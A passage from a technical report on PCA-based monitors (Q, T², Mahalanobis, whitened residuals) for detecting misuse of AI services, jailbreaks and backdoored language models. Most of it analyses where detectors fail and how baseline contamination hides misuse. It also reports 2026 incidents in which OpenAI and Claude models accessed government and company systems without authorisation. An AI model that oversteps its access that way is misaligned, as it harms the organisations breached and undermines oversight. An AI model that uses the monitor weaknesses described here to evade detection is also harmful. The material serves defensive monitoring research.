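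Misuse can be harder to detect with T² than with Q. If the 4-unit shift were along the first component, whose variance is 3.0, Q would not change. T² would rise by 16/3 on average, from 2 to 7.3, so it would usually stay under the limit for that hour. *Quantum Spectral Anomaly Detection* (2026), in its review of the classical method, describes Q as the usual default when there are only normal data to learn from. T² also needs a reliable choice of components and stable estimates of their variances.

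If Q and T² each have a false alarm rate of 1 percent, their combined rate is almost 2 percent. Centofanti therefore gives each statistic half the acceptable overall rate, which raises the Q limit in the example to 5.90 and the large-sample T² limit to 10.60. The combined rate rises with each additional chart. Bisheh and colleagues used a separate T² chart for each of the five phases of the gearbox test, so they divided the overall rate among the five charts.

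### Limits from held-out data

An operator can also set the limits without a formula, placing each at the value exceeded by a share α of the tuning observations. Centofanti does this for both statistics. This method doesn't require Gaussian data, but it does require enough tuning observations. If the next normal observation comes from the same distribution as N tuning observations, the probability that it exceeds the m-th largest of them is m/(N + 1). Centofanti's example has 144 ship voyages, 104 for training and 40 for tuning. With 40 voyages, even a limit at the largest observed value has an expected false alarm rate of 1/41, or 2.4 percent, so a 1 percent limit would require extrapolation. With 1,000 tuning observations, a 1 percent limit is feasible, but the actual false alarm rate would typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points.

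When data are too scarce to split, Camacho and colleagues leave out each baseline observation in turn, fit the model to the rest, and score the omitted observation. They then move each limit until the share of baseline observations above it equals α. But neighbouring hours in a log often resemble each other, so leaving out a single hour may be too lenient a test, and leaving out whole days is safer.

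*Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) sets both limits together, based on the average number of observations until the first false alarm. The procedure draws many random sequences from the tuning set, records when each first crosses either limit, and adjusts the limits until the average reaches a chosen value. This average is easier to interpret than a rate. A combined rate of 2 percent means a false alarm every 50 observations on average, or about every two days for an account checked hourly. But random sampling discards the original order of events, so the procedure doesn't capture any tendency of false alarms to arrive in bursts.

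An alarm limit can also combine a formula with held-out data. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a chemical plant in which language models choose the response to equipment faults and PCA provides the warning. Their limit is the larger of the theoretical value and the observed 99th percentile, and an alarm requires the statistic to exceed it three times in a row. These rules reduce false alarms but make detection slower and misses more common.

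### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume Gaussian data. Camacho and colleagues argue that component scores are approximately normal because each is a weighted sum of many features, and such sums tend to be normal. This argument is less convincing for telemetry in which one or two features dominate a component, or a feature such as retries is zero in most hours. The share of observations above the limit can then differ from the intended share. If 4 percent of tuning observations exceed a 1 percent limit, and reviewers find nothing wrong with them, the operator should set the limit from the observed quantile instead of the formula.

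The covariance matrix is also estimated, whereas Jackson and Mudholkar assumed it was known, so new normal observations tend to have a larger Q than those in the training set. An average Q well above θ₁ in the tuning set is a sign of this.

Successive observations should be independent, but usage at 10 a.m. is a good predictor of usage at 11 a.m. If the correlation between one hour and the next is 0.8 and fades geometrically after that, 1,000 hours of data determine the mean only about as precisely as 111 independent hours would. Correlation also makes false alarms cluster. An hourly false alarm rate of 1 percent produces an average of about 1.7 false alarms per account per week, and with strongly correlated data they might all fall on Monday morning.

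A random split between training and tuning hides this problem, because each tuning hour has close neighbours in the training set. Camacho and colleagues fitted the model to the first 1,000 minutes of their firewall logs, after removing outliers, and found that both statistics were about four times as large on average in the later minutes. When they assigned minutes to the two sets at random, the ratio was close to 1 for small k. The later minutes may have contained more security incidents, so drift in normal traffic may not explain the whole difference. Training on earlier data and tuning on later data is still better for setting limits.

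All of these limits require a clean baseline. Anomalies in the training set inflate the variances, and anomalies in the tuning set raise the observed quantiles. Unlike the other failures, contamination produces fewer alarms, so an operator who only looks for excessive false alarms will not notice it.

### Choosing k

The table shows how k affects the six-feature example. It uses the 4-unit misuse along the component with variance 0.2, the Jackson–Mudholkar limit for Q, and the large-sample limit for T², with both limits at 1 percent.

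| k | Variance retained | Q limit | Expected Q under misuse | T² limit | Expected T² under misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14.6 | 19.0 | 6.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 5.06 | 17.2 | 9.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 90% | 2.55 | 16.6 | 11.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 95% | 1.52 | 16.3 | 13.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.66 | 0.1 | 15.1 | 85 |

With k = 1, the second component (variance 1.8) becomes part of the residual, and its normal variation raises the Q limit to 14.6. The misuse still exceeds this limit on average, but a shift of 2 units would have an expected Q of only 7.0 and would usually go undetected. At k = 3, the same 2-unit shift has an expected Q of 4.6 against a limit of 2.55. At k = 5, the misuse lies inside the normal subspace, so a monitor using only Q would miss it, but T² rises to 85 because it divides by the small variance of 0.2. A monitor using both statistics would catch the misuse at every k in the table.

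A large k looks harmless in this example because the eigenvalues are assumed to be known. When they are estimated, each extra component also captures chance patterns in the training set that new data will not repeat. Camacho and colleagues therefore consider keeping too few components less harmful than keeping too many. In their firewall logs, the ratio of Q in later data to Q in the training data grew rapidly once k was large enough, which would cause many false alarms.

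Several rules for choosing k are in common use:

- Share of variance: keep enough components to reach a fixed percentage. Centofanti gives 70 to 90 percent as the usual range. Vyas and Mercangöz kept 23 components of 42 features, which retained 95.6 percent.
- Scree test: plot the eigenvalues in order and stop at the bend, or knee, where they level off.
- Kaiser's criterion: with standardised features, keep every component whose eigenvalue exceeds 1.
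- Parallel analysis: keep the components that explain more variance than the corresponding components of random data.
- Cross-validation: hide part of the data and keep the number of components that predicts it best.

In the six-feature example, the scree test and Kaiser's criterion both give k = 2, while a variance rule gives 2 at 80 percent, 3 at 90 percent and 4 at 95 percent. These methods can disagree much more on real data. On the scaled firewall counts, Camacho and colleagues got 9 components from cross-validation and about 16 from a variance rule, and they thought both numbers were probably too high.

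### Ringberg's experiments on two networks

The main evidence that the choice matters comes from internet traffic. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, ran the detector code written by Lakhina and colleagues on one week of traffic from Abilene and from Geant, a network that connects European research institutions. They measured entropy rather than traffic volume. Entropy describes how evenly traffic is spread over source addresses, destination addresses and ports. They then examined the alarms by hand and counted one as false if the entropy only seemed to fluctuate at random, or if the traffic involved was too light to interest an operator.

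Their false positive rate is the share of alarms that were false, whereas α is the share of normal observations that raise an alarm. A stricter limit cannot increase α, but they point out that it can increase their rate, because it may eliminate some true alarms before the false ones.

When Geant traffic was grouped by the router where it entered the network, the false positive rate ranged from 3.1 to 15.8 percent as k varied between 2 and 6. When traffic was grouped by input link, the rate rose from 9.2 percent at k = 6 to 31.6 percent at k = 8. The threshold was much easier to adjust, because a stricter one always reduced the number of alarms and usually reduced the share that were false.

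How traffic was grouped also affected the results at any given k. Grouping by entry router produced the fewest alarms and the lowest false positive rate, because each router carries so much traffic that only large anomalies stand out. Grouping by input link included many nearly idle links whose entropy jumped after small changes, and on Abilene at least 40 percent of alarms were false at every k tested. Ringberg and colleagues preferred an intermediate grouping on Abilene, with one group for each pair of entry and exit routers. They couldn't try it on Geant because they required at least as many time intervals as measurements. Geant's 552 pairs, with four entropy values each, make 2,208 measurements, which would have required 23 days of data.

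None of the standard rules reliably found the best k. Ringberg and colleagues judged the best values to be 2 for Abilene's entry routers, 3 for Geant's and 5 for Abilene's router pairs. The scree test was often within one or two of these values, giving 3 for the router pairs, for example. But on Geant, a difference of that size could multiply the false positives. Parallel analysis kept far too many components, and Kaiser's criterion did even worse. A rule from earlier traffic studies keeps components until one contains a spike of more than three standard deviations. It gave zero for Abilene's entry routers and 2 for Geant's, where it produced about three times as many false positives as k = 3. The variance rule did no better. Abilene's input links needed at least 95 components to reach 90 percent of the variance, while the scree plots had knees between 2 and 6.

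The study has no miss rates because its team could examine only anomalies that had raised an alarm. The team therefore judged the "best" k by the number of alarms and how many looked false. They also compared values of k at a 90 percent threshold, far looser than the 99.9 percent Lakhina and colleagues chose. And they concede that some alarms probably counted as false only because the software attributed them to the wrong part of the network. These weaknesses affect the exact percentages more than the finding that k matters and that no rule predicted the best value.

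### Two replies

Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May, in *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2009), blamed correlation over time. They had three weeks of traffic from one link of SWITCH, a Swiss internet provider, measured in 28 ways every 15 minutes. They fitted PCA to the first two days and kept 8 components, enough to capture 95 percent of the variance. At best, they detected 90 percent of the anomalies they had labelled in UDP traffic, with false alarms in 49 percent of normal intervals. They then transformed Q as Jackson and Mudholkar describe, which should have given it a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but its mean over the fitting data was 10.58.

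Subtracting the average daily and weekly pattern, along with a running mean, reduced this bias to 2.2. The monitor then detected over 95 percent of anomalies with 22 percent false alarms. Brauckhoff and colleagues also tried joining several successive observations into one vector, so that PCA could learn how each interval relates to those before it. Removing the pattern and joining two intervals gave the best results, with 93 percent detection at just under 7 percent false alarms. Longer vectors worked less well in the second and third weeks, apparently because traffic had changed since the model was fitted.

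The improvement is large, but correlation over time can't be the direct cause of the bias. Shuffling the fitting intervals would not change the covariance matrix, the components, any value of Q or the mean of 10.58. A more likely cause is that daily cycles make the measurements far from Gaussian. Removing the cycles would partly correct this. The remaining error rate of 7 percent is also high for practical use. At 96 intervals a day, it means nearly seven false alarms daily from a single link. Brauckhoff and colleagues did not test how sensitive the corrected method is to k, so they do not address Ringberg's main finding.

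Camacho and colleagues instead argued that Lakhina's group and its critics had overlooked decades of industrial practice. Industrial practitioners use T² as well as Q, fit the model only after investigating and removing anomalies, and do not choose k by share of variance. Camacho and colleagues tested this approach on a small network of 100 virtual machines requesting pages from a web server. They cleaned the baseline by finding and removing malware they had planted there, then staged denial-of-service attacks, data theft and a drop in the number of active users. Of 113 one-minute intervals, 40 were anomalous.

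| Scaling | k | Lakhina's method, Q only | Camacho's method, Q and T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred only | 2 | 11 detected, 0 false alarms | 34 detected, 0 false alarms |
| Centred and scaled | 1 | 22 detected, 23 false alarms | 37 detected, 5 false alarms |
| Centred and scaled | 4 | 37 detected, 2 false alarms | 37 detected, 2 false alarms |

Camacho's method did well in all three settings and the Q-only method in just one. Brauckhoff and colleagues' method, with two intervals per vector and k = 3, detected 14 anomalies with one false alarm. In the firewall logs, adding the previous minute to each vector mostly caused the same anomalies to be flagged twice.

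But T² cannot account for the whole advantage. Adding a second alarm to Q cannot reduce the number of false alarms, yet with k = 1 the number fell from 23 to 5. The limits must have changed too, probably because Camacho and colleagues adjusted theirs by leaving out one observation at a time. With k = 4, the two methods had identical results, so T² made no difference there. The comparison supports using both statistics with well-calibrated limits, but it doesn't separate the benefit of adding T² from the benefit of better calibration.

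The test by Camacho and colleagues is also small, with two hours of artificial traffic and three settings. They did not rerun Ringberg's data, which came from Geant, a working international network from which nobody could first remove every anomaly. An AI service is more like Geant than like the 100 virtual machines in this respect. For the firewall logs, they argue that different values of k reveal different anomalies, all of them real. But they base this on the four most extreme minutes for each statistic, and false alarms are more likely close to the limit.

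The replies differ on how to choose k. Brauckhoff and colleagues found that 5 components, enough to capture 95 percent of the variance, distorted both the slow and the fast changes in their traffic, and that 12 reproduced them better. Camacho and colleagues favor fewer components than the variance rule gives and describe finding a good selection method as an open problem.

None of these experiments used telemetry from AI systems, so operators of these systems have to test k on their own logs. They can fit models with several values of k to the earlier part of a baseline, then divide the average Q and T² in the later part by their training averages. Where a ratio rises steeply as k increases, the model has too many components. To compare the remaining values, operators can insert known misuse, such as the 4-unit shift in the example, and measure miss rates at the same false alarm rate. If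 neighbouring values of k give very different results, the features or the grouping of accounts may need to change before k is chosen.

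## What the method detects in model activations

An activation monitor can catch misuse only if misuse produces activations unlike those in the baseline. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether harmful or abnormal inputs do this. All four found some separation, but the amount varied widely between models and tasks. For language models, three of the studies report mainly AUROC and don't set an alarm threshold in advance. The fourth, which introduced the FrameShield detector, did set one in advance, so its test is closest to what an operator would do.

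### FrameShield: a whitened residual

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Many jailbreaks keep the harmful request and change only its presentation. For example, someone who wants to cheat in an online exam asks for a film scene in which a character explains how. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani et al., 2026) describes such a prompt as a goal combined with a framing. FrameShield checks the framing for anomalies.

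The method first converts the activations into two shorter vectors, one for the prompt's goal and one for its framing, using a small neural network attached to one layer of the unmodified language model. The researchers trained this network on GoalFrameBench, a collection of 6,269 prompts that they built by having GPT-4.1 rewrite known jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Some rewrites keep the goal and change the framing, and others do the reverse. Training pulls the framing vectors of two prompts together if the prompts share a framing and pushes them apart otherwise, and it treats the goal vectors the same way. It also discourages overlap between each prompt's two vectors and requires that they jointly reconstruct the original activations.

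The anomaly score uses only the framing vector:

1. Compute the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts, then their mean and covariance matrix.
2. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues λ of this matrix, and choose r so that the first r components account for 80 percent of the variance.
3. For a new prompt, subtract the mean and compute the score tᵢ along every component.
4. Whiten the result by dividing each tᵢ by √λᵢ.
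5. Discard the first r values, then square the rest and add them up.
6. Flag the prompt if the sum exceeds the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with d − r degrees of freedom, where d is the length of the framing vector.

The score is s = tᵣ₊₁²/λᵣ₊₁ + … + t_d²/λ_d. Q is the same sum without the division by λᵢ. FrameShield uses the directions of Q with the scaling of T², and adding T² for the first r components to s would give the squared Mahalanobis distance.

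The difference matters in the earlier example with six features, where the four residual components had variances of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A shift of 4 units along any one of them gives an expected Q of 17.2. After whitening, the expected score is 31 for a shift along the component with variance 0.6, 84 for variance 0.2, and 164 for variance 0.1. The 1 percent limit for the whitened score is 13.3.

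Whitening also simplifies the limit, because the whitened score has exactly a chi-square distribution for Gaussian data with a known covariance, so Jackson and Mudholkar's approximation is unnecessary. But the score divides by the smallest eigenvalues, which are the hardest to estimate. If the framing vectors had 500 entries and the covariance matrix were estimated from 1,200 prompts, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new normal prompt would average about 1.7 times its theoretical value, mostly because of the low-variance directions. The 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with 400 degrees of freedom is only 12 percent above its mean, so most normal prompts would raise an alarm.

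### How well the 5 percent limit held

Farzam and colleagues tested FrameShield on eight open models, with prompts from GoalFrameBench. They compared it mainly with JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations. They report accuracy and F1 but no false alarm rates, although the detection threshold should have flagged 5 percent of harmless prompts.

The false alarm rates can be estimated from the published figures. If all eight models were tested on the same set of prompts, those figures are consistent only if about half the prompts were harmful. A detector that catches a share t of harmful prompts and flags a share f of harmless ones then has an accuracy of (t + 1 − f)/2 and an F1 of 2t/(1 + t + f). Solving these equations for t and f gives the last two columns of the table. Rounding in the published figures could change each estimate by about five percentage points.

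| Model | JBShield accuracy | FrameShield accuracy / F1 (last layer) | Harmful prompts caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.79 | about 70% | about 5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.70 | nearly all | about 80% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.75 | nearly all | about 65% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.79 | about 90% | about 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.74 | about 60% | under 5% |
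| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.74 | about 95% | about 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.79 / 0.76 | about 65% | about 10% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.76 / 0.75 | about 70% | about 20% |

FrameShield was more accurate than JBShield on seven of the eight models, so the residual contains information about these attacks. But the chi-square limit seems to have produced close to its intended false-alarm rate on only two or three models. On Llama 2, it flagged almost everything. Badly estimated eigenvalues would raise the rate on every model, so they can't explain why the models differ. More likely, the framing vectors depart from a Gaussian distribution in different ways on different models. An operator could avoid this problem by setting the limit from held-out harmless prompts.

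A second version of FrameShield chooses the layer at which the scores of 125 harmless and 125 harmful calibration prompts differ most. Its accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 and beat JBShield's on all eight models. But it needs labelled attacks and was less stable when the test covered topics missing from the baseline, such as fraud or misinformation. Accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.81 to 0.59 on Vicuna 13B, but rose by 0.06 or 0.07 on three other models.

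On the original jailbreaks from which GoalFrameBench was developed, the last-layer version looks much better, with accuracies between 0.81 and 0.97. These figures are not comparable with those of the other detectors, because the share of harmful prompts in the tests differs. For Mistral, FrameShield's accuracy of 0.92 and F1 of 0.64 imply that at most about one in six of its test prompts was harmful, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy above 0.8. JBShield's 0.88 on both measures implies that at least 40 percent of its test prompts were harmful.

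### LatentBiopsy: an angle instead of a distance

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) presents LatentBiopsy, a method that needs no harmful prompts for fitting and no extra neural network. Its baseline is 200 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public collection. The method computes the first principal component, c, of their last-token activations at one layer. For a new prompt with activation vector f, it computes the angle θ between f and c, where cos θ = f·c/|f|. The anomaly score depends on how many standard deviations θ is from the baseline's average angle, in either direction.

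An angle and Q can flag different activations. Suppose the baseline mean is zero and the one retained component points along the first axis. The activation (3, 4) makes an angle of 53 degrees with this axis, and its residual has a length of 4, so Q is 16. Doubling the activation to (6, 8) leaves the angle unchanged but raises Q to 64. Changing the sign of the first entry to get (−3, 4) leaves Q at 16 but changes the angle to 127 degrees. If normal prompts have angles near 53 degrees and a Q near 16, Q would flag only the second activation and LatentBiopsy only the third.

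Something like the third case occurred in the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the average angle was 104 degrees for ordinary prompts and 78 degrees for harmful ones. At these angles, 94 percent and 96 percent of the activation's squared length lies outside the component, respectively. A residual computed from the same uncentred activations would therefore barely distinguish the two groups if their lengths were similar. The score along c changes much more, from −0.25 to +0.21 of the activation's length. LatentBiopsy is thus closer to T² with one component than to Q, and its success doesn't show that harmful prompts leave the normal subspace. In a variant with two reference directions, AUROC was highest when Llorente-Saguer kept only the ten dimensions with the most variance, which also suggests that the useful information was in the leading directions.

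The test used three versions of two small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, and one altered to remove its ability to refuse. The harmful prompts were 520 instructions from AdvBench. AUROC for separating these from 520 other Alpaca prompts ranged from 0.937 to 0.964, and removing refusal changed it by no more than 0.005, so the detector doesn't seem to depend on the model's tendency to refuse. For separating them from 250 XSTest prompts, which are harmless but sound dangerous, AUROC was 1.000 on all six models. A simpler score, based on the angle to the average activation, was slightly better on two models and worse on the other four.

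Llorente-Saguer did not test an alarm limit, and the results depend heavily on where it is set. At the threshold that catches 90 percent of the harmful prompts, the reported precision implies false alarms on 7 to 13 percent of the Alpaca prompts. The harmful prompts cluster tightly at about 2.4 standard deviations from the normal average, while a limit that gives 1 percent false alarms on Gaussian data is at 2.58. By the published means and standard deviations, this limit would catch only 2 to 26 percent of the harmful prompts, depending on the model. A nominal 5 percent limit, at 1.96, would catch nearly all of them.

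The tight clustering may be an artefact. The harmful prompts' angles had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for ordinary prompts. Llorente-Saguer thinks this is most likely because AdvBench prompts follow a narrow template. If so, part of the high AUROC may reflect sentence structure rather than harm. Llorente-Saguer also chose each model's layer using the test data, though AUROC varied by less than 0.08 between layers. The study did not include prompts written to evade the detector.

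### Where Mahalanobis distance worked on "quirky" models

Sometimes the anomaly is in how the model reaches its answer rather than in what the user wants. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to recognise such cases from the model's internals. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested it for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to imitate two kinds of character, answering correctly when the prompt had an "Alice-like" name and following a faulty rule when it had a "Bob-like" name.

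The baseline contained only easy questions with four Alice-like names. The test used hard questions and names not in the baseline, and the detector had to score the Bob-like prompts as more anomalous. One of the main detectors was the Mahalanobis distance from the baseline mean. The table shows its AUROC, averaged over layers.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.89 | 0.93 |
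| Subtraction | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Multiplication | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Squaring | not reported | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.81 | 0.51 (rule not learned) |
| Sentiment | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.55 | 0.53 (rule not learned) |
| Science questions | 0.46 | 0.42 (rule not learned) |

The detector performed much better on arithmetic than on the other tasks. Combining the scores from several layers raised AUROC on Llama to 1.000 for four of the five arithmetic tasks. For three of the low Llama results, the model never learned to treat the two characters differently, so the detector didn't really fail. But the model did learn to do so for city populations and sentiment, and the detector was still close to chance.

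There are also signs that the distance did not measure faulty reasoning. Mistral hardly changed its behaviour between characters in modular addition, yet AUROC was 0.88, so the detector probably responded to something else in the prompt. The original version of the data had only two names, Alice and Bob, and detectors could do well by recognising the name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral stayed the same or fell on every task except modular addition, often by a lot. The detector was also slightly better when both characters would give the same answer than when they would disagree (on Llama, for example, AUROC was 0.750 versus 0.712).

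On the science questions, a harmless change in the data misled the method. The answer was "true" for over 99 percent of the easy questions and "false" for over 99 percent of the hard ones. This accident of the dataset made even the normal test questions unlike the baseline. AUROC fell below 0.5, so normal questions tended to score as more anomalous than the anomalies.

Other ways of measuring distance gave similar results. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis detector and a detector based on nearby baseline points had a correlation of 0.97. A method called quantum entropy did better. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral, compared with 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance, and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.741. It finds directions in which a batch of unlabelled new data varies more than the baseline. Because it needs a batch, it suits a periodic review of logs better than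 an immediate alarm. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but not yet when they are high.

### Why distance is a weak sign of misuse

Some misuse is no more unusual than harmless use. If a toxicology student and a poisoner send the same prompt in the same context, the model computes the same activations for both, so no activation score can tell them apart. If such prompts are common in the baseline, neither will raise an alarm.

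Disguised attacks can resemble harmless prompts. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of seven families of jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 8B with those of several harmless datasets by plotting them on three principal components. The attack families occupied different regions of the plots, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including those from XSTest. A monitor that used T² on those three components would have trouble telling the overlapping attacks from harmless prompts. But the plots omit the other dimensions, on which Q depends, and the attacks could be far from harmless prompts there. Dang and colleagues say that the plots can't settle whether the original activations share a single safety direction.

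LatentBiopsy's perfect separation on XSTest is consistent with this, because its harmful prompts were plain instructions from AdvBench, while many of the jailbreaks in the plots disguise the request through role-play, encoding or translation. The XSTest result also shows that a harmless prompt with alarming words need not have unusual activations.

FrameShield faces a related difficulty, because harmless requests can have the same framing as attacks. GoalFrameBench includes a film scene in which a character protects creative work from piracy, worded much like the exam-cheating scene. A detector that isolated the framing perfectly could not tell the two scenes apart. In practice, framing explained 22 to 29 percent of the variance in the framing vectors, and the goal explained 18 to 26 percent. This remaining information about the goal may be part of why FrameShield worked at all.

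Harmless prompts also differ from one another, sometimes by as much as they differ from attacks. Dang and colleagues propose a defence that monitors how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens and intervenes when this spread rises above that prompt's own baseline. On Llama 3.1 8B, it blocked 97 percent of jailbreaks and refused 1.4 percent of harmless but sensitive requests. Without the per-prompt baseline, it blocked 94 percent of jailbreaks but refused 78 percent of the harmless requests. Attention spread is a different signal from Q, but a fixed baseline for Q has the same weakness if users' ordinary prompts vary widely.

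The choice of harmless test data can hide this problem. When Dang and colleagues used attention spread to separate harmful requests from school mathematics problems, the best layers had an AUROC close to 1. Those two groups differ in topic, format and vocabulary as well as in harm. A more useful test would compare misuse with harmless requests on the same subjects from the service's actual users. It should also set the alarm threshold beforehand, because misuse is rare and most alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate is low.

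### Functional attribution

Activations can also be altered so that harmful behaviour looks normal to detectors that rely on them. Partly for this reason, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) proposes a method that tests whether the model produces an answer by the same means as its answers to a set of trusted examples, rather than measuring distances between activations.

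The method makes a long series of small random changes to the model's weights, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, it measures the loss on the model's own answer to the new prompt and on each trusted example. The loss is higher when the model assigns the output a lower probability. If the answer depends on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. The score is the average correlation, and a low value indicates an anomaly.

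The method is based on the theory that a hidden behaviour must depend on weight changes that hardly affect normal behaviour, because otherwise ordinary testing would reveal it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this in a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions in the space of weights to account for 90 percent of the squared gradient of the loss on normal images, compared with 1,605 on images with a hidden trigger. They have not verified this pattern in large models.

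Their main tests used backdoors, which are responses that a model has learned to give only when a trigger is present. In Gemma 2 2B, with a fixed phrase as the trigger, the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC rose as the backdoor became better established, from 0.779 after 1,024 training samples to 0.903 after 2,048 and 0.943 after 4,096. Functional attribution stayed at 0.999 or above throughout. In a harder test, the model gave the backdoor response whenever a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.554, barely above chance, although the model gave the backdoor response to 97 percent of the triggered prompts. The best other detector based on activations reached 0.761, and functional attribution reached 0.982.

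These differences are large, but the language-model results are again only AUROCs, measured on inputs where the model behaved as its trainers intended. For image models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its best result, which an operator can't do in advance. They also report a perfect AUROC on a quirky addition task, in which Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum and so believes that 12 + 14 = 36. The baseline and the test used only the two original names and equally difficult questions, so this version lacked the changes that had made the task harder for Johnston's team.

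The method is also slow. On an H100 processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, it took 26 seconds. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a fast activation monitor first and running functional attribution only on the prompts it flags. If the first monitor flagged 1,000 prompts a day, checking them with Gemma would take a little over three hours. But this two-step process can't catch attacks that the first monitor misses, and in the biography test a Mahalanobis monitor would have missed most attacks at any low false alarm rate.

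Functional attribution may not help with ordinary misuse either. In the backdoor and quirky tests, the model had learned a second way of producing answers, and the method detected when the model used it. When a model gives a dangerous answer through the same mechanisms it uses for harmless requests, its losses may well correlate normally with those on the trusted examples. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not test this case.

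## How anomalies in the baseline hide later misuse

A subspace monitor's definition of normal behaviour comes from the baseline, so it includes any misuse that the operator fails to remove. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (Yuan and Wu, 2022) distinguishes two assumptions about unlabelled training data. The usual one is that anomalies are present but rare, and the stricter one, which Yuan and Wu call the one-class setting, is that there are none. The formulas for the Q and T² limits depend on the stricter assumption because they treat all the variance in the baseline as normal.

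### Unauthorised actions that came to light late

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model assigned to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions gained access to non-public parts of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI discovered this only in mid-August, while reviewing older training and evaluation activity after a different incident. It first notified the government on 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Australian inquiry will also examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and confirmed that its models had accessed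 Australian government websites without authorisation.

In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. The exercises were supposed to run without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes the company as saying that neither it nor its evaluation partner knew of the mistake until July. Anthropic found the three incidents by searching 141,006 evaluation runs.

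Even that search missed a set of transcripts, which in August turned out to contain a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

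Nobody has reported that any of these runs became part of a subspace monitor's baseline. The cases show only that the companies' logs contained unauthorised actions that had gone unnoticed. But an operator who fitted a monitor in July to June's logs would have had no labels for identifying and removing those actions.

The incidents were a tiny share of everything these companies recorded. One accounted for four of the 141,006 runs, or about 0.003 percent, and a share that small hardly affects a fitted model unless the anomalies are extreme. The share can be much larger in a narrow baseline. If an operator fits a separate model to 50 runs of one exercise, four bad runs make ε 8 percent. In a model of a single account, a stolen key used constantly for three days out of thirty contaminates 10 percent of the hours.

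### The six-feature example with misuse in the baseline

The earlier example had six standardised features for each account-hour, with variances of 3.0, 1.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along the principal components. The operator kept two components, and the 1 percent limits were 5.06 for Q and 9.21 for T². Misuse that moved an account-hour 4 units along the component with variance 0.2 was easy to detect because it raised Q to 17.2 on average.

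Now suppose that a share ε of the baseline hours contains this misuse. The mean of these hours lies a distance a from the normal mean in a fixed direction, and they vary around it as much as normal hours vary around theirs. Suppose also that the baseline is large enough to ignore sampling error, which keeps the arithmetic exact.

The operator would normally compute the features' standard deviations from the contaminated data too. This makes no important difference in this example, because the component weights all six features equally and so the misuse raises all six standard deviations by the same factor. Every measurement shrinks in proportion, and so do the limits on Q.

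### Subspace capture

Misuse in the baseline adds variance along its own direction. The mean of the contaminated baseline is at εa instead of zero, so normal hours lie εa to one side of it on average, and misuse hours lie (1 − ε)a to the other side. The average of the squares of these distances, weighted by the share of each kind of hour, is

(1 − ε) × ε²a² + ε × (1 − ε)²a² = ε(1 − ε)a²

The ordinary variance λ comes on top of this, so the total variance along the misuse direction is

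λ + ε(1 − ε)a²

The variances along the other five components stay the same. PCA ranks directions by variance, whatever its source. Once the total variance along the misuse direction exceeds the k-th eigenvalue of the clean baseline, that direction replaces the weakest component in the normal subspace.

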